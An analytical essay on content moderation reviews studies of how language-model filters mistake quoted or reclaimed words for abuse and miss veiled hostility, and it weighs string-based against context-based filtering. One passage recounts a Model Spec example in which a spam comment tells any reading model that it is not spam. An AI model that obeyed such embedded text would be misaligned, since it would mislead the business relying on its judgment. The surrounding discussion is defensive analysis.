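### Replies that repeat what they oppose

Gligorić and colleagues used their 1,826 pairs of harmful posts and replies to measure how often language models confuse mention with use, and whether this confusion leads them to flag counterspeech. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech. The replies to misinformation came from social media and from people recruited to write them. The researchers asked each model whether a text used harmful language or only mentioned it, and separately whether the text was hate speech or misinformation.

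| System and subject | Replies mistaken for use | Replies wrongly flagged | Harmful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, hate speech | 20.00% | 8.89% | 20.00% |
| GPT-4, misinformation | 23.44% | 10.21% | 8.02% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, hate speech | 6.82% | 11.11% | 22.22% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, misinformation | 8.05% | 22.11% | 13.85% |
| Perspective API (toxicity score), hate speech | Not tested | 20.00% | 36.67% |

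The hate-speech figures are rough. The margin of error is about 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4's 20 per cent and 5 points for its 8.89 per cent.

A model that takes quoted words in a reply as the writer's own has, in Goffman's terms, picked the wrong principal, and it may treat someone who objects to a slander as someone who spreads it. GPT-4's answers fit this explanation. It wrongly flagged 15.78 per cent of the replies in which it had mistaken mention for use, more than three times the 4.54 per cent rate for the others. Most of these mistakes, however, did not lead to a wrong flag.

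That result combines both subjects, and most of its strength comes from misinformation, where the rates were 16.03 and 4.2 per cent. For hate speech they were 12.5 and 6.9 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo also show that confusing mention with use is not the only cause of wrong flags, since it made that mistake less often than GPT-4 but flagged more of the replies. It may have correctly identified a mention and still classified the words as unacceptable.

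GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.15 per cent of replies that defended Jewish people but only 0.76 per cent of those that defended migrants. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a similar gap, and it also correctly flagged 98 per cent of the hateful posts about Jewish people but only 54 per cent of those about migrants. It seems to have been more likely to flag any text about some groups, whether the writer attacked or defended them.

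Unexpectedly, GPT-4 was apparently more likely to wrongly flag a patient correction of a claim about vaccines than an angry denunciation. The words "vaccine", "gene" and "please" were unusually common in the replies to misinformation that it wrongly flagged, while "fake", "lying" and "misleading" were unusually common in those it let through.

GPT-4 made more mistakes on replies that contained quotation marks. It wrongly flagged 25 per cent of replies to misinformation with quotation marks and 9.84 per cent of those without. Gligorić and colleagues had expected this, because people tend to put quotation marks around the harshest language. For replies to hate speech, the rates were 28.57 and 7.23 per cent. That comparison is weak evidence, because 28.57 per cent equals two replies out of seven, which suggests a very small sample.

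### What a better prompt repaired

Gligorić and colleagues then gave GPT-4 a definition of use and mention, and told it that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful. They added worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, deciding first whether the writer used or mentioned the words. The share of replies to hate speech that GPT-4 wrongly flagged fell by 83 per cent, from 8.89 to 1.55 per cent, and the share for replies to misinformation fell by 59 per cent, to 4.18 per cent. GPT-4 still caught 77.6 per cent of the hateful posts, down from 80, and 89.6 per cent of the misinformation, down from 92.

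The improvement supports the view that the confusion had caused many of the wrong flags, but the prompt both explained the distinction and set a policy that mention is acceptable. If GPT-4 had already recognized some mentions and flagged them because its instructions didn't allow them, the policy alone could have corrected those cases. Either way, the prompt is useful to a platform, though the trade-off was worse with a weaker model. GPT-3.5 Turbo's wrong flags on misinformation fell by 73 per cent, but it also caught 27 per cent fewer of the posts that were misinformation. Gligorić and colleagues also warn that people could disguise harmful content as counterspeech to get it past such a filter.

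Newer models do better on at least the simplest cases. For *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) generated 163 pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In 72 of the pairs, both sentences contain the same slur for a woman, but only one condemns it. The other pairs contrast slur-free misogyny with a respectful remark on the same topic. A system gets credit for a pair only if it labels both sentences correctly, which exposes systems that flag everything or nothing. On the pairs with slurs, the best of five simple classifiers labelled 93 per cent of sentences correctly but only 82 per cent of pairs. A leading language model labelled every sentence in the full set correctly.

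A perfect score on sentences built from 40 templates doesn't show that the model would classify untidy forum replies correctly. The labels are also debatable. The main example of a slur in use translates as "She was called [SLUR]", which sounds more like a report of an insult than an insult. The model's answers matched the designers' labels on such sentences, but other readers might label them differently.

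Yadav and Bhardwaj also show how a test can overstate a classifier's accuracy. They examined a public collection of Hinglish comments in which the publishers had replaced offensive words with coded placeholders. Only the misogynistic comments contained placeholders, so a rule that flagged every comment with a placeholder classified all 500 correctly while ignoring the rest of the text.

### Why quotation hardly affected a study of Reddit

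If filters often mistake mentions for abuse, studies that use them might exaggerate how abusive counterspeech is. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* and found almost no effect. They studied people whose first comment in one of 104 hateful Reddit communities contained hate speech, and the replies those people received. Perspective scored the counterspeech as 88 per cent more toxic on average than replies in the same communities that were neither hate speech nor counterspeech.

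The researchers then deleted all block quotes from the counterspeech, replaced common slurs with the word "person" and scored it again. The average score barely changed, so they concluded that mentions of hate speech were probably too rare to distort the estimate much.

This is compatible with the results from Gligorić and colleagues, because rare cases have little effect on an average. If 3 per cent of replies mention a slur, and removing it lowers their scores by 0.3 on Perspective's scale from 0 to 1, the average across all replies falls by only 0.009. A filter could still delete most of the replies that mention a slur.

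The two studies also examined different kinds of reply. Experts writing rebuttals usually restate the claim they are rebutting. The Reddit replies that Hickey and colleagues quote are mostly short and repeat little of what they answer, such as "Says who", "ok incel" and "That's a bit of a generalization, don't you think?" Another begins "You're a dipshit" and goes on to defend transgender women. Its writer both opposes hate speech and insults somebody, so a filter that flags the reply is not treating mention as use.

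The check could also have missed some mentions, because the researchers removed only block quotes that Reddit users had marked with a special character. A reply that repeated "being forced fed" without marking it would have kept those words. For slurs, however, the check removed more than mentions, because replacing slurs with "person" also removed those that counterspeakers had used as insults of their own, and the average still hardly changed.

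The study also gives some idea of what is lost when a filter deletes counterspeech. Newcomers who received counterspeech were 2.0 percentage points less likely to post in another discussion in the same community, while those who received hateful replies were 3.1 points more likely to. The effect of counterspeech was the same size when the researchers excluded toxic replies. The researchers matched newcomers with similar first comments and histories but did not assign replies at random, so some other difference may have contributed. They also could not tell whether the people who left had changed their views or just moved to another website.

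Hickey and colleagues identified counterspeech by giving a version of Llama 3.3 70B each reply, the comment it answered and the comment before that. When the model labelled a reply counterspeech at least four times out of five, human readers agreed in 81 per cent of cases. Older, specialized classifiers did much worse in an earlier round of testing. A fairly recent model can therefore often recognize counterspeech when given the conversation, though the test provides little evidence of how much it missed.

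### Five commercial services

Many websites buy moderation services that score text for hate or abuse. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and to Perspective, between March and August 2024. They used four human-labelled text datasets.

The same service could be too lenient on one collection and too strict on another. On the machine-written ToxiGen texts, where much of the hostility is indirect, Perspective flagged only 1.2 per cent of harmless texts but missed 75.4 per cent of hateful ones. On HateXplain, a collection of short and often explicit social media posts, it flagged 42.3 per cent of harmless posts and missed 20.6 per cent of hateful ones. Google's service was the strictest on HateXplain, flagging 76.8 per cent of harmless posts and missing 4 per cent of hateful ones. When Hartmann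 and colleagues gave it 200 hateful and 200 harmless ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, it flagged 385 of the 400.

One audit tested the effect of single words by replacing a term for a minority with one for the corresponding majority and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. Most of the minority terms raised the moderation score. The word "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to push many harmless sentences over a threshold. Terms for Latinos often had no such effect or lowered the score slightly.

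The researchers also hid words in misclassified texts to see which ones influenced the scores, and two of them read about 2,000 of these texts to work out why they were misclassified. Counterspeech made up 6 to 9 per cent of each service's wrong flags, and reclaimed language 0 to 10 per cent. Neutral or descriptive sentences that named a group caused more of the wrong flags at most services, and more than half of them at Google's.

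The 6 to 9 per cent figures are counterspeech's share of each service's errors, not the rate at which the service wrongly flags counterspeech. A service could flag every piece of counterspeech, and counterspeech would still make up a small share of its errors if the collections contained little of it. The audit therefore shows that all five services make this kind of mistake, but not how often a person who answers hate speech should expect to lose a post. The readers also thought that the service was right and the label wrong in some cases, including 13 per cent of Perspective's supposed false alarms.

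### Reclaimed slurs and the missing author

The same word can be a reclaimed slur or an attack, depending largely on who says it. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether current moderation methods can tell the two apart. They used 300 social media posts, 100 each for the n-word, the b-word and a slur for gay men that they call the f-word. At least five members of the targeted community had rated each post. By majority vote, about 59 per cent of the uses were reclaimed and the rest derogatory.

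The researchers tested four general language models and four systems built for moderation, with Perspective for comparison. They measured agreement with the raters by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A system that labelled a random 59 per cent of the posts as reclaimed would agree with the raters about 52 per cent of the time, giving a kappa of about 0. A system that labelled the same share but agreed with the raters on 66 per cent of the posts would have a kappa of about 0.3, and perfect agreement would give 1. On the three slurs combined, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, for which nearly every kappa was negative.

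The moderation system WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use. But its developers built it mainly to check people's requests to chatbots, and these were posts. Chance and Chang counted its verdict "harmful request" as "derogatory", so the result shows how the tool performs when a platform uses it outside its main purpose. LlamaGuard 3 gives a category as the reason for its verdict, and that category was nearly always "hate", whether the raters had called the use reclaimed or derogatory.

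The raters and the models did not always get the same question. The raters' question began "Suppose the author is in-group", meaning a member of the targeted group. The models' basic prompt was only about whether the use was reclaimed or derogatory and did not mention the author. Without that information, a model might reasonably have labeled a friendly-sounding slur derogatory, and the scoring would have counted that as an error.

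A longer prompt told the models to assume that the author belonged to the community. It also defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory", described eight kinds of context and asked the models to consider the social setting. With this prompt, four of the six models that could take added instructions identified reclaimed uses better, and two did worse. Because all these instructions were added together, it is impossible to tell which of them helped. Adding only the sentence about the author to the basic prompt would have separated its effect from that of the other instructions.

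Even with the longer prompt, no system's overall kappa rose above 0.30, so missing information about the author does not explain all of the disagreement. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system were right more often than a program that labeled every post as reclaimed.

The raters' labels record how a post would read if an insider had written it, but outsiders may have written some of the posts. A moderator who knew that a post came from an outsider might rightly remove it, even though the raters had called the slur reclaimed. A platform therefore can't rely on these labels alone to decide what to delete.

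The longer prompt clearly changed the models' explanations. Words from its definitions, such as "camaraderie", "pride" and "low opinion", became prominent. "Reclamatory", another word from the prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. Details that models had mentioned without prompting, such as a playful or affectionate tone, largely disappeared. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how models justify decisions more than how they make them. However, repeating a definition's words is weak evidence of shallow reasoning, since a careful human moderator would also cite the rule. The two models whose decisions got worse are better evidence that definitions alone are not enough.

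Chance and Chang tested ShieldGemma, a moderation system from Google, after adding a statement to its policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The system's F1 score for reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the audit. But its estimated probability of a violation fell for derogatory uses as well, by an average of 0.06, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones. For the n-word, the reductions were almost equal, at 0.13 and 0.15. The system had mostly become more lenient rather than better at telling the two uses apart, and this raised its score because it had been flagging too many reclaimed uses.

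The audit appeared in 2026 but tested models from about 2024, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). The results may still apply to cheap filters in use today, but they don't show how well the strongest current models would do.

### Hostility without forbidden words

A filter that depends on offensive words also misses hostile speech that avoids them. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) calls this "soft hate speech", meaning text that sounds reasonable but leads readers towards excluding or blaming a group. In the paper's example, a writer says that groups that increase crime harm the community, and adds that a certain group increases crime in the town. The writer leaves readers to conclude that the group should be expelled.

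The researchers started from 16,426 posts whose hatefulness was open or thinly disguised and used a language model to identify the position each one took. To produce the basic soft version, they worked backwards from that position to a widely shared value and a factual-sounding claim that would together suggest it. They ranked the results, had people check them and kept 4,745. A second version replaced the group's name with a coded reference. A third turned the argument into a natural-looking post with disclaimers and hints.

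The table gives the share of posts that systems recognized as hateful. The average covers all 12 systems in the test.

| System | Original post | Soft argument | Group in code | Hints and disclaimers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 82.2% | 61.1% | 37.0% | 10.7% |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | 71.2% | 16.5% | 5.2% | 0.6% |

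LlamaGuard3-1B, a smaller relative of the system that flagged so many reclaimed slurs in Chance and Chang's study, here missed nearly every post that expressed hostility through hints. ShieldGemma-2B also detected far fewer of these posts than of the originals. GPT-5-mini, the strongest system on the subtlest posts, still missed half of them.

People had trouble with some of these posts too. Three trained annotators checked 500 examples of each version. By majority vote, they could infer a hostile position from 85 per cent of the soft arguments, 76 per cent of the coded versions and 64 per cent of those with hints and disclaimers. The systems' 21.2 per cent on the subtlest posts is therefore more fairly compared with about 64 per cent than with 100, which still leaves a large gap.

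Su and colleagues tested whether the models failed to reconstruct the argument or failed to recognize hostility at all. They gave three models the argument's unstated step, for instance that the group harms our community. Qwen3-4B then recognized 92.4 per cent of the subtlest posts, up from 23.0 per cent. They conclude that the models had been missing a step of reasoning. But the added step is itself an openly hostile sentence about the group, so the model may have reacted to that sentence without connecting it to the post.

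The main test contained no harmless posts, so it measured missed hate speech but not wrong flags. A system that flagged everything would have scored 100 per cent. This omission matters most for politics and economic class, the subjects on which the systems did worst, because hostile posts about them often resemble ordinary arguments about policy. A system trained only to score higher on this test might start flagging people who cite crime figures in good faith.

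## Should a harm filter judge strings or speech acts?

Anyone who builds a harm filter has to decide whether it should judge strings or speech acts, and both kinds of filter make mistakes. A string filter, whether a word list or an elaborate classifier, uses only the text, so it gives the same words the same verdict wherever they appear. An act filter also uses the context, so it may treat the same words differently when one writer is making a threat and another is reporting it.

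### The case for strings

String filters are fast and cheap, and they need only the text, so a platform can run one on every post and anyone who has the program can reproduce its decisions. Critics rightly object that this treats people unfairly, since an abuser and the person who answers the abuse may get the same verdict. But people who judge speech acts are inconsistent too. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets and agreed only moderately on what counts as hate speech.

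A false story about the writer's purpose also has no effect on a string filter. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public guidelines for how its models should behave, describes a user who says he is a 41-year-old father of two daughters, is thinking of voting for a certain candidate, and wants the assistant to change his mind. OpenAI wants the assistant to offer general arguments but no persuasion tailored to him. Otherwise, anyone could get such material by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate.

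Defenders of act filters can answer that false stories are a reason to distrust what writers say about themselves, but not to ignore all context. A platform's records show where a reply appeared and which post it answers. Someone can stage an exchange between two accounts, but that takes more effort than typing "for educational purposes".

The best argument for judging strings is that some text does damage no matter who produces it, such as a stranger's home address or a recipe for a weapon. OpenAI forbids its models to give precise instructions for making methamphetamine, even to someone with a historical question. It allows almost no exceptions for context. The main one is that a model may translate, summarize or reformat dangerous text that the user has supplied, because the user already has it.

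However, these rules apply to the information in a text rather than to its strings. OpenAI treats a recipe written backwards, in cipher or in another language as the same recipe. It lets a model give out the phone number of a mayor's office but not the mayor's personal number, even though the digits alone don't show which is which. In Austin's terms, the harm comes from the sense and reference of the words, which belong to the locutionary act, and hardly depends on the speaker's purpose. The argument therefore supports a filter that recognizes dangerous information and ignores the reasons for giving it, rather than one that matches words.

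### The case for acts

"I know where you live" can be a threat from a stalker, a report in a victim's statement to the police, or a friendly tease from a neighbour offering a lift home. A filter that judges only the string must treat all three alike, so it will be wrong about at least one. The same speech act can also take many forms. A diner can ask for the salt by saying "Can you pass the salt?" or "This food needs salt!", and threats can vary just as much, so no list of phrases will cover every threat.

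OpenAI gives two examples in which the information requested is the same but the speech act differs. In the first, a user wants to build a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre and asks for its volume in order to buy enough explosives. The assistant should refuse. In the second, a user just asks for the volume of a spherical bomb of that size, and the assistant should answer that it is 4π/3, or about 4.2, cubic metres. Refusing the first user prevents very little, since the formula is in school textbooks. OpenAI's reason for refusing is that helping someone who has announced a criminal plan would implicitly endorse the plan.

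The obvious objection is that the first user can leave out the plan and ask again. OpenAI accepts this weakness. It wants the assistant to tell a shopkeeper about common shoplifting methods, even though a thief could pose as a shopkeeper, and it relies on other measures, such as action against the user's account, to deal with such misuse. It also tells the assistant not to question users about their intentions to decide whether to refuse. Accepting this weakness is reasonable where a wrong guess does little damage, but it would be reckless for requests about nerve agents, where a rule about content is better.

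On Austin's account, much of the evidence about which speech act someone performed is public, which weakens another objection, that judging acts requires mind-reading. A filter can use that evidence only if it has access to it, and for years one of the largest platforms told its moderators not to look at it.

### A quotation attributed to Goebbels

In October 2020 a Facebook user posted a quotation wrongly attributed to Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. It said that arguments should appeal to emotions and instincts, and that truth matters less than tactics. The user meant to compare this attitude with Donald Trump's presidency but added no comment, and Facebook removed the post. In *Nazi quote* (2021), the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, ordered Facebook to restore it.

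Facebook had an unpublished list of dangerous people. It treated any quotation attributed to someone on the list as support for that person, unless the post itself made another purpose clear. Comments from the user's friends suggested that they had understood the comparison, but Facebook's moderators considered only the post. The user had posted the same quotation two years earlier, when nobody reported it and Facebook's automated systems didn't detect it. Facebook's "memory" feature, which shows people their old posts, later prompted the user to share it again, and Facebook removed only the second post.

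The Oversight Board found that the quotation did not promote Nazi ideology. It said moderators should have considered the quotation's content, other users' responses, where the user lived, and the election campaign then under way. The Board objected mainly that Facebook had this context and didn't use it, which made the removal disproportionate. But it accepted that a platform of Facebook's size may have to remove some posts about dangerous organizations when the context is insufficient.

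The Oversight Board's *Goebbels Quote* (2023) describes four more removals. Each user had posted a saying attributed to Goebbels, that a lie told a thousand times becomes the truth, with a caption criticizing present-day false information. Facebook had faulted the first user for leaving out this kind of caption. Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, removed the four posts anyway and restored them only after the Board asked about them. In *Goebbels Quote Bundle* (2023), Meta agrees that none of the posts supported the Nazi regime. Five successful appeals can't show how often such mistakes happen, but these four show that a post can be removed even when its writer supplies the context.

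### A classification of harms by act

Hate filters usually look for attacks. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) examines a broader group of harms, which occur when a system presents some groups of people as lesser, as all alike or as non-existent. Using Austin's distinctions, it classifies the system's behaviour as the illocutionary act and the harm as a perlocutionary effect. The harm is that an unjust ranking of social groups becomes more entrenched.

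| Act | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Presents a group's members as alike and different from other people, and treats some trait as a mark of genuine membership | "[Group] should be [trait]" |
| Demeaning | Disempowers a group by setting it apart from others, without treating a trait as a mark of membership | "Why are [group] always whining?" |
| Erasing | Denies or ignores differences between people that matter socially | "There's no such thing as [group]" |

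None of these examples depends on a slur. Corvi and colleagues divide each act into smaller patterns and group the patterns by what they share. For example, a speaker can compare a group to babies, ask why its members always whine, or demand that they be disciplined, and all three present adults as children. Even praise can demean people if it reduces them to one admirable trait, such as bravery in the face of adversity.

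The classification also helps researchers decide what to measure. An earlier list of representational harms included people's reduced ability to take part in public debate. Corvi and colleagues point out that this is an effect of a system's output, so researchers can't detect it by reading the output and would have to study how people behave over time.

The classification has two weaknesses as a blueprint for a filter. It has no category for repeating a stereotype in order to reject it. Corvi and colleagues hold that an output entrenches a ranking as soon as it reproduces a picture of the world that involves that ranking. Taken literally, this could make a history lesson about propaganda harmful. It also ties the effect so closely to the act that the distinction between them, which is the main appeal of using Austin, becomes less useful.

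The classification's other weakness as a filter is political. Its patterns of erasure include saying that a group shouldn't get special treatment, which many people would consider an ordinary opinion about policy. A filter that blocked every pattern would silence one side of some public arguments. Corvi and colleagues designed the classification to measure what systems produce, and it suits that purpose better because a researcher can count a sentence without deleting it.

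### Whose act a model's output is

To judge an act, people normally ask who performed it. When a chatbot tells someone to drop a lit match into a smelly cellar, Goffman's three roles help divide that question into parts.

| Candidate | Role it could fill | Why the fit is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| DampDave, whose post was in the training text | Author of the idea and some of the words | He wrote them for other readers and never endorsed them |
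| The model | Animator, and author of any new wording | People dispute whether it can commit itself to anything |
| The company that trained or deployed it | Principal | Nobody there chose this sentence or agrees with it |
| The user | Author of the question, and principal of any view they ask the model to express | This user wanted a remedy and had no view to express |

No candidate fits the role of principal well, so people disagree about who is speaking.

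One view is that the model itself makes assertions. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, assumes this. Anthropic wants Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and defines a sincere assertion as a genuine first-person claim. This view fits the way people use chatbots, and it allows an answer to be judged dishonest as well as wrong. Corvi and colleagues object to ascribing intentions to systems that are not sentient. If an assertion requires an intention, their objection implies that models never make assertions.

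Some accounts locate the meaning of a model's output in the hearer. A model imitates the conventions of human speech, and a person who knows those conventions takes the output as a statement, a request or an insult. This approach avoids speculation about the model's mind, but it can't treat every reader's interpretation as correct. Otherwise, a satirical article would become news whenever someone believed it. A better test is what a reasonable person would take the output to be, given the conversation in which it appeared.

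Models may be unsuited to some speech acts even if they can perform others. Corvi and colleagues recount an argument by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that models should not express feelings, which they lack, or make promises, which they can't keep after the conversation ends. They also should not perform official acts such as marrying people, because they lack the authority. Statements, and sometimes instructions, are more suitable. So when a chatbot gives bad household advice, it fails at a task that people have good reason to give it.

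Some of a model's outputs are performances. If a user asks for a villain's speech, the threats are openly pretence. Anthropic calls such statements performative and does not count them as lies, but its definition requires both parties to know that the words don't directly express the speaker's own views. A rival view treats everything a model writes as performance, because the model has learned from millions of voices, can continue in any of them, and has been trained to play a helpful assistant. On this view, its advice is like an actor's promise on stage. But a person who asks about a cellar has not agreed to a performance, so the answer is still advice, just as an actor who leaves the theatre in a doctor's costume and tells a stranger to stop taking their pills has given medical advice, even if the actor is still in character.

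The remaining view is that companies speak through their models, as a government speaks through a press secretary. This view is most convincing when someone has written the position down. For example, OpenAI lets businesses that build on its models instruct the assistant to argue against affirmative action, and notes that the user may not know about the instruction. The business is then clearly the principal. The view is less convincing when nobody foresaw the answer. When users press the assistant to take a side in a debate, OpenAI wants it to remind them that the answer doesn't necessarily reflect its developer's opinion.

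Such a disclaimer may establish who holds an opinion, but not who is responsible for harm. The maker of a heater can be to blame for a faulty valve without having said anything, and a company can likewise be responsible for advice about matches even if it isn't the speaker.

These views therefore suit different outputs, and a filter can use both. Its decision has to depend on what a reasonable user would take the output to be doing and what that user might then do. The filter has to make this decision before the answer appears, but people can settle questions of blame afterward.

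### Whether a joke repeated as advice is a new act

Suppose the chatbot answers, "Some homeowners suggest using a lit match." One could argue that the chatbot intended nothing by this and only passed on DampDave's joke to somebody who didn't recognize it as one. On this account, the fault is in how the joke was transmitted.

The comparison fails because a postal worker doesn't answer questions. The user asked what to do about a smell, and by convention a reply that names a method is advice. Advice that the adviser doesn't believe is still advice, just as Austin's insincere promise is still a promise. DampDave's readers were browsing a humour board and got a laugh, while the chatbot's user has a cellar that may contain gas and wants a remedy. The hearer, the purpose and the likely result have all changed, so it makes sense to treat the chatbot's answer as a new act with its own harm.

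A speech act can cause harm even when it fails. Austin held that some acts misfire when the wrong person performs them, so a critic of the conclusion above could argue that a chatbot perhaps has no standing to advise anyone. But a couple "married" by a ship's purser may still set up house together because they believe they are husband and wife, and a user may still strike a match because of advice that was technically void. A filter that checked only for successful acts would miss this harm, which is another reason to ask what a reasonable user would understand.

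"Some homeowners suggest" is phrased as a report, but the report is false because nobody seriously suggested the match. A report of what others recommend also works as a recommendation when it is given to someone who has asked for help, unless something cancels it. The answer "There is an old joke about dropping in a match, but never do this, because the smell could be gas" mentions the same idea but cancels the recommendation by advising against it.

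A filter that checked only whether the source was harmless would pass both answers, because DampDave's post harmed nobody. A filter that searched for the word "match" would block both. To separate them, a filter has to judge each answer in the context of its conversation. OpenAI already tells its models to avoid advice that could cause immediate physical harm if it is wrong, and a filter can apply that rule without knowing where the idea came from. There is also reason to be strict in such cases, because Anthropic generally holds Claude to a higher standard for content that nobody requested than for content that somebody did, and this user had not asked for a joke or for a way to start a fire.

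### What developers tell their models about quotation and fiction

The *Model Spec* and the constitution describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully match the *Model Spec*. The rules also change. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for users under 18 two months after the October version used here. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still calls the document OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour.

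OpenAI applies a version of the use–mention distinction to instructions. By default, a model should treat commands inside quotation marks, attached files or web pages as information about what somebody wrote, rather than obey them. In one example, a business asks the model whether a comment is spam. The comment advertises a cryptocurrency and tells any language model reading it that it is not spam. The model should answer that the comment is spam. If a user pastes in text without marking it as a quotation, the model should try to work out where the pasted text begins and ends.

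A model that quotes hateful language also needs to make its critical stance explicit. OpenAI imagines a user who asks for an example of propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, with an explanation of why it is harmful. In the acceptable answer, the model quotes an antisemitic leaflet from the 1930s, identifies it as propaganda and explains how it dehumanizes people. In the unacceptable one, it quotes the same words with a rough date and adds only that the slogan was common at the time. Both answers mention the slogan, but only the acceptable one explicitly criticizes it. Facebook's rule about Goebbels was similar, except that Facebook removed a post if the user left out the critical comment, whereas a model can write the comment itself.

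The rules for fiction are looser. OpenAI lets its models write in character and invent official statistics for a satirical article, but they must never produce sexual content involving minors, even in fiction. The user who asked for the satire knows that the statistics are false. If the user posts them online without a label, they become the same kind of text as the satirical story about eating rocks, and OpenAI can't retract them.

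Anthropic has a similar rule for answers that assume some framework. If someone asks what a tarot card means, Claude can explain it without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes clear that Claude is describing a practice. Anthropic wants more care with subjects such as alternative medicine, mainly because an answer may be honest and still cause harm. The distinction between honesty and harm helps explain what was wrong with ChatGPT's rituals for Molech. Describing a rite within a religion or a game need not be dishonest, but the rituals included practical instructions for cutting oneself, which are dangerous in any framework.

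### What each kind of mistake costs

The choice between the two approaches also depends on how many errors each makes. Suppose 100,000 messages contain a phrase on a platform's blocklist, and the writer uses the phrase to attack someone in 60,000 of them and only mentions it in the other 40,000. A string filter that blocks them all catches every attack but wrongly blocks 40,000 messages.

Now suppose the platform uses a classifier with the error rates that Gligorić and colleagues measured for GPT-4 on hate speech, which wrongly flagged 8.89 per cent of replies and missed 20 per cent of hateful posts. It would wrongly block 3,556 messages and miss 12,000. Let r be the cost of a missed attack divided by the cost of a wrongly blocked message. Blocking everything is better only if

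40,000 < 3,556 + 12,000 × r

which means that r must be more than about 3.04. A platform should therefore prefer the blunt filter only if it considers a missed attack over three times as bad as a wrongly blocked message.

When the prompt explained the distinction between use and mention, GPT-4's two error rates were 1.55 and 22.4 per cent. The table also includes that version and the option of blocking nothing.

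| Policy | Wrongly blocked | Missed | Cheapest when r is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | 0 | 60,000 | Below 0.01 |
| Classifier with the distinction explained | 620 | 13,440 | 0.01 to 2.04 |
| Classifier without it | 3,556 | 12,000 | 2.04 to 3.04 |
| Block everything | 40,000 | 0 | Above 3.04 |

The explanation that made GPT-4 fairer to people who quote is therefore worth using only if a miss is less than about twice as bad as a wrong block. The exact limits are uncertain because the test was small. Given the margin of error for missed posts alone, blocking everything could become the better choice once a miss is anywhere from about 2.1 to 5.3 times as bad as a wrong block.

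The proportion of messages that are attacks matters even more. If only a fifth were attacks, blocking everything would be worthwhile only if a miss were over 18 times as bad as a wrong block. If nine-tenths were attacks, it would be worthwhile even if a miss were only about half as bad as a wrong block. The same classifier could therefore suit a forum for history teachers but not a board full of abuse. A platform can use some context without interpreting individual messages by estimating this proportion for each community.

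The right value of r depends on the kind of harm. Missing a credible threat may be hundreds of times worse than blocking a news report for an hour, while missing a mild insult may be less serious than silencing someone who objects to it. The calculation doesn't apply to a working weapon recipe, because blocking a quotation of it isn't a mistake.

### Screening first and judging afterwards

Attacks make up most of the invented mix but very few of the messages on a real platform. Tonneau and colleagues used a record of all public tweets from one day in September 2022 and estimated that on average 0.29 per cent of tweets in the eight languages they studied were hateful, or 290 in every 100,000. If a classifier screened 100,000 such tweets, missed a fifth of the hateful ones and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, deleting everything it flagged would remove 232 hateful tweets and 997 harmless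 ones.

Tonneau and colleagues found that no classifier could catch most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many others, whatever the threshold. GPT-5.1, a general language model, caught much of the hate, but most of the tweets it flagged were not hateful. Many of the wrongly flagged tweets were crude or aggressive but did not attack a protected group. Others quoted or mentioned hate speech.

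The same classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful ones were among the 3.2 per cent with the highest scores. A team that read the top 3,200 of 100,000 tweets would find about 145 of the 290 hateful ones, or one in every 22 tweets read. This suggests using a fast program that uses little more than the words to pick out what deserves attention, then having people decide what the writer was doing.

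Tonneau and colleagues simulated such a system. Reviewers started with tweets that had a high hate score and drew many reactions from other users in the first ten minutes. The researchers used this early engagement to estimate how many people would see a tweet. With the number of moderators Twitter reported for six languages, reviewers would have prevented an average of 24.5 per cent of exposure to hate. Preventing 80 per cent of it in English would have cost about 1.3 per cent of the company's global annual revenue, compared with a maximum fine of 10 per cent of turnover under Britain's Online Safety Act. Preventing the same share in all eight languages would have cost 7.9 per cent. The cost varied with the amount of text and the quality of the classifier, and Arabic needed at least ten times as many moderators as German.

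These figures weaken the argument that only string filters are affordable, at least for a large company and its best-served languages. Twitter was not close to achieving this. Five months after the hateful tweets appeared, about 80 per cent were still online, and Twitter had been no more likely to remove the violent ones than the rest. However, the simulation mainly estimates the cost of reviewers' time, and doesn't establish how well they would recognize quotation or irony. Facebook's moderators had time to read the Goebbels post but were told to ignore the comments below it. A second stage is useful only if its reviewers have more information than the first stage had and are allowed to use it.

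Reviewers in the second stage may never see hostility that contains no offensive words, because the first stage tends to give it a low score. A platform can send them some low-scoring posts as well, such as those that other users have reported and a small random sample. Tonneau and colleagues suggest showing a doubtful post to fewer people instead of deleting it, which does less damage if the writer turns out to have been quoting someone.

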